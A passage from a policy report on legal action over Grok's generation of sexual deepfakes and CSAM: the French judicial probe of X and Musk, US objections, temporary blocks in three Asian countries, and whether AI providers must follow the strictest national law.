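The interviews on 20 April were voluntary, as Turki (2026) notes in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*, and Musk did not attend. Noude reports that prosecutors responded that his absence would not stop them. In May they opened a judicial investigation into nine suspected offences. The most serious for the subject of this report is complicity in possessing CSAM and in distributing it as an organised group. Acting as an organised group raises the maximum sentence for distribution to ten years.

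If Musk and the other suspects ignore a summons, the investigating judges can still place them under formal investigation by issuing a warrant. They had apparently not done this to Musk by late August. French courts can also try a defendant who never appears. A conviction would be hard to enforce in Texas, but it could keep Musk out of Europe and put at risk any assets the companies hold there.

### American objections

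France needs American help to get evidence held in the United States, but the Justice Department refused in April, according to a letter obtained by the Wall Street Journal. CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026) quotes the department's complaint that France was using criminal law to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions". Fortune reports that the department also accused France of interfering with an American business. Paris prosecutors said they knew nothing of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence.

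The objection is reasonable for some of the investigation. Holocaust denial is legal in the United States, and the First Amendment would probably prevent an American prosecutor from policing the political balance of an algorithm. The objection is much weaker for CSAM, which the United States also bans and has promised by treaty to help suppress. The prosecutors could have asked for help with the images alone, but they put all nine suspected offences into one case, which made it easier for Washington to refuse everything.

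In March they had also sent the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, their suspicions about a plan to raise the value of X and xAI. This gave American officials their own reason to look at the matter. The merged company planned to list its shares in June.

According to Lawfare, there is no real chance that Musk will be arrested the way Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, was when he landed near Paris in 2024. It notes that Durov is a French citizen, while Musk is an American who has his government's support. French police can arrest foreigners too, so that support matters more than the difference in citizenship.

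American pressure extends beyond France. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners from entering the United States. One of the campaigners heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which soon afterwards published the estimate of three million sexualised Grok images. When Britain's prime minister said in January that all options were open against X, a Republican member of Congress threatened sanctions on Britain. Such pressure may make governments more reluctant to enforce their laws against American companies, though it does not change what those laws require.

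### Three countries that blocked Grok

Some governments blocked Grok without going to court. Indonesia was the first, on 10 January 2026, and its communications minister called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did so on 16 January, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime.

All three blocks were short, and ended after the company promised or made changes:

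- The Philippines restored access on 21 January, after xAI agreed to remove certain tools.
- Malaysia restored it on 23 January, after X said that it had added safety measures.
- Indonesia restored it on 1 February, on conditions, after X gave written commitments.

The blocks produced commitments within weeks, while the Paris case has gone on for months without a charge. But it is hard to know how much the blocks achieved. X announced its worldwide restrictions on 14 January, when two of the blocks were only days old and regulators in larger markets were also threatening action. A government can verify that a feature has been removed, but a promise of better filters is harder to check, and people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June. A block also cuts off all lawful use of the service, and users can often get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their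 location.

Japan's Cabinet Office asked X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January to make improvements, but had received no answer a week later. It could have issued guidance under Japan's AI law, but that law has no penalties. Irish police pursued individual images, and by early March they had 244 investigations connected with Grok, about half of them concerning suspected CSAM.

### Must a provider follow the strictest country?

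A provider can make a hosted model behave differently in different places. The provider can estimate a user's location from their IP address, and often has a billing address or telephone number as well. X used location-based blocks in January 2026, xAI changed Grok for Minnesota, and Civitai blocked all users in Britain.

Courts have long expected this of online companies. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo said this was technically impossible. The judge appointed experts, who estimated that the company could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked them where they were. Yahoo then banned most such items everywhere, partly because having a single rule was simpler.

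A single worldwide rule makes sense for realistic sexual images of children. Most countries ban them, and mainstream companies have little interest in offering the ones they could lawfully provide in Japan or the United States. Following the strictest country's law therefore sacrifices almost no lawful expression.

Laws on drawings differ between countries, so a Tokyo company that runs a manga generator may be acting lawfully at home while producing pictures that are criminal in Australia. The company can refuse Australian customers or filter their requests without imposing Australian standards on Japanese artists. Some Australians will use a VPN, but if the company has made a serious effort to exclude them, a prosecutor will find it hard to show that it meant to help them, or even that it accepted that they would commit crimes.

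A company that publishes its model for download cannot keep it out of particular countries. The hosting site can refuse visitors from Australia, but someone in Japan can download the file and send it there. A licence that forbids use in Australia creates only a contractual promise. The developer therefore has to decide before release what the model will be able to draw for users in every country.

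In theory, an open-weight developer is exposed to the strictest law in the world. The need to prove a guilty mind reduces that exposure, because most countries will not convict a developer merely because it knew its model might end up there. Someone who adapts a model to make drawings that are legal in their own country has less protection from bans on the tool itself. Once the new offence is in force, a British court could treat the adapted model as a CSA image-generator, and anyone in England who knowingly kept a copy would be committing a crime.

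In practice, a developer's legal risk depends mostly on which countries can reach its staff, money or customers. A large company with offices in Dublin, London and Sydney has to take all three legal systems seriously. An anonymous hobbyist may be able to ignore them safely until the police in his own country investigate him. This gives the most cautious developers the heaviest legal burden. Governments can correct this imbalance only by cooperating on cases where their laws already agree, starting with images of real children.
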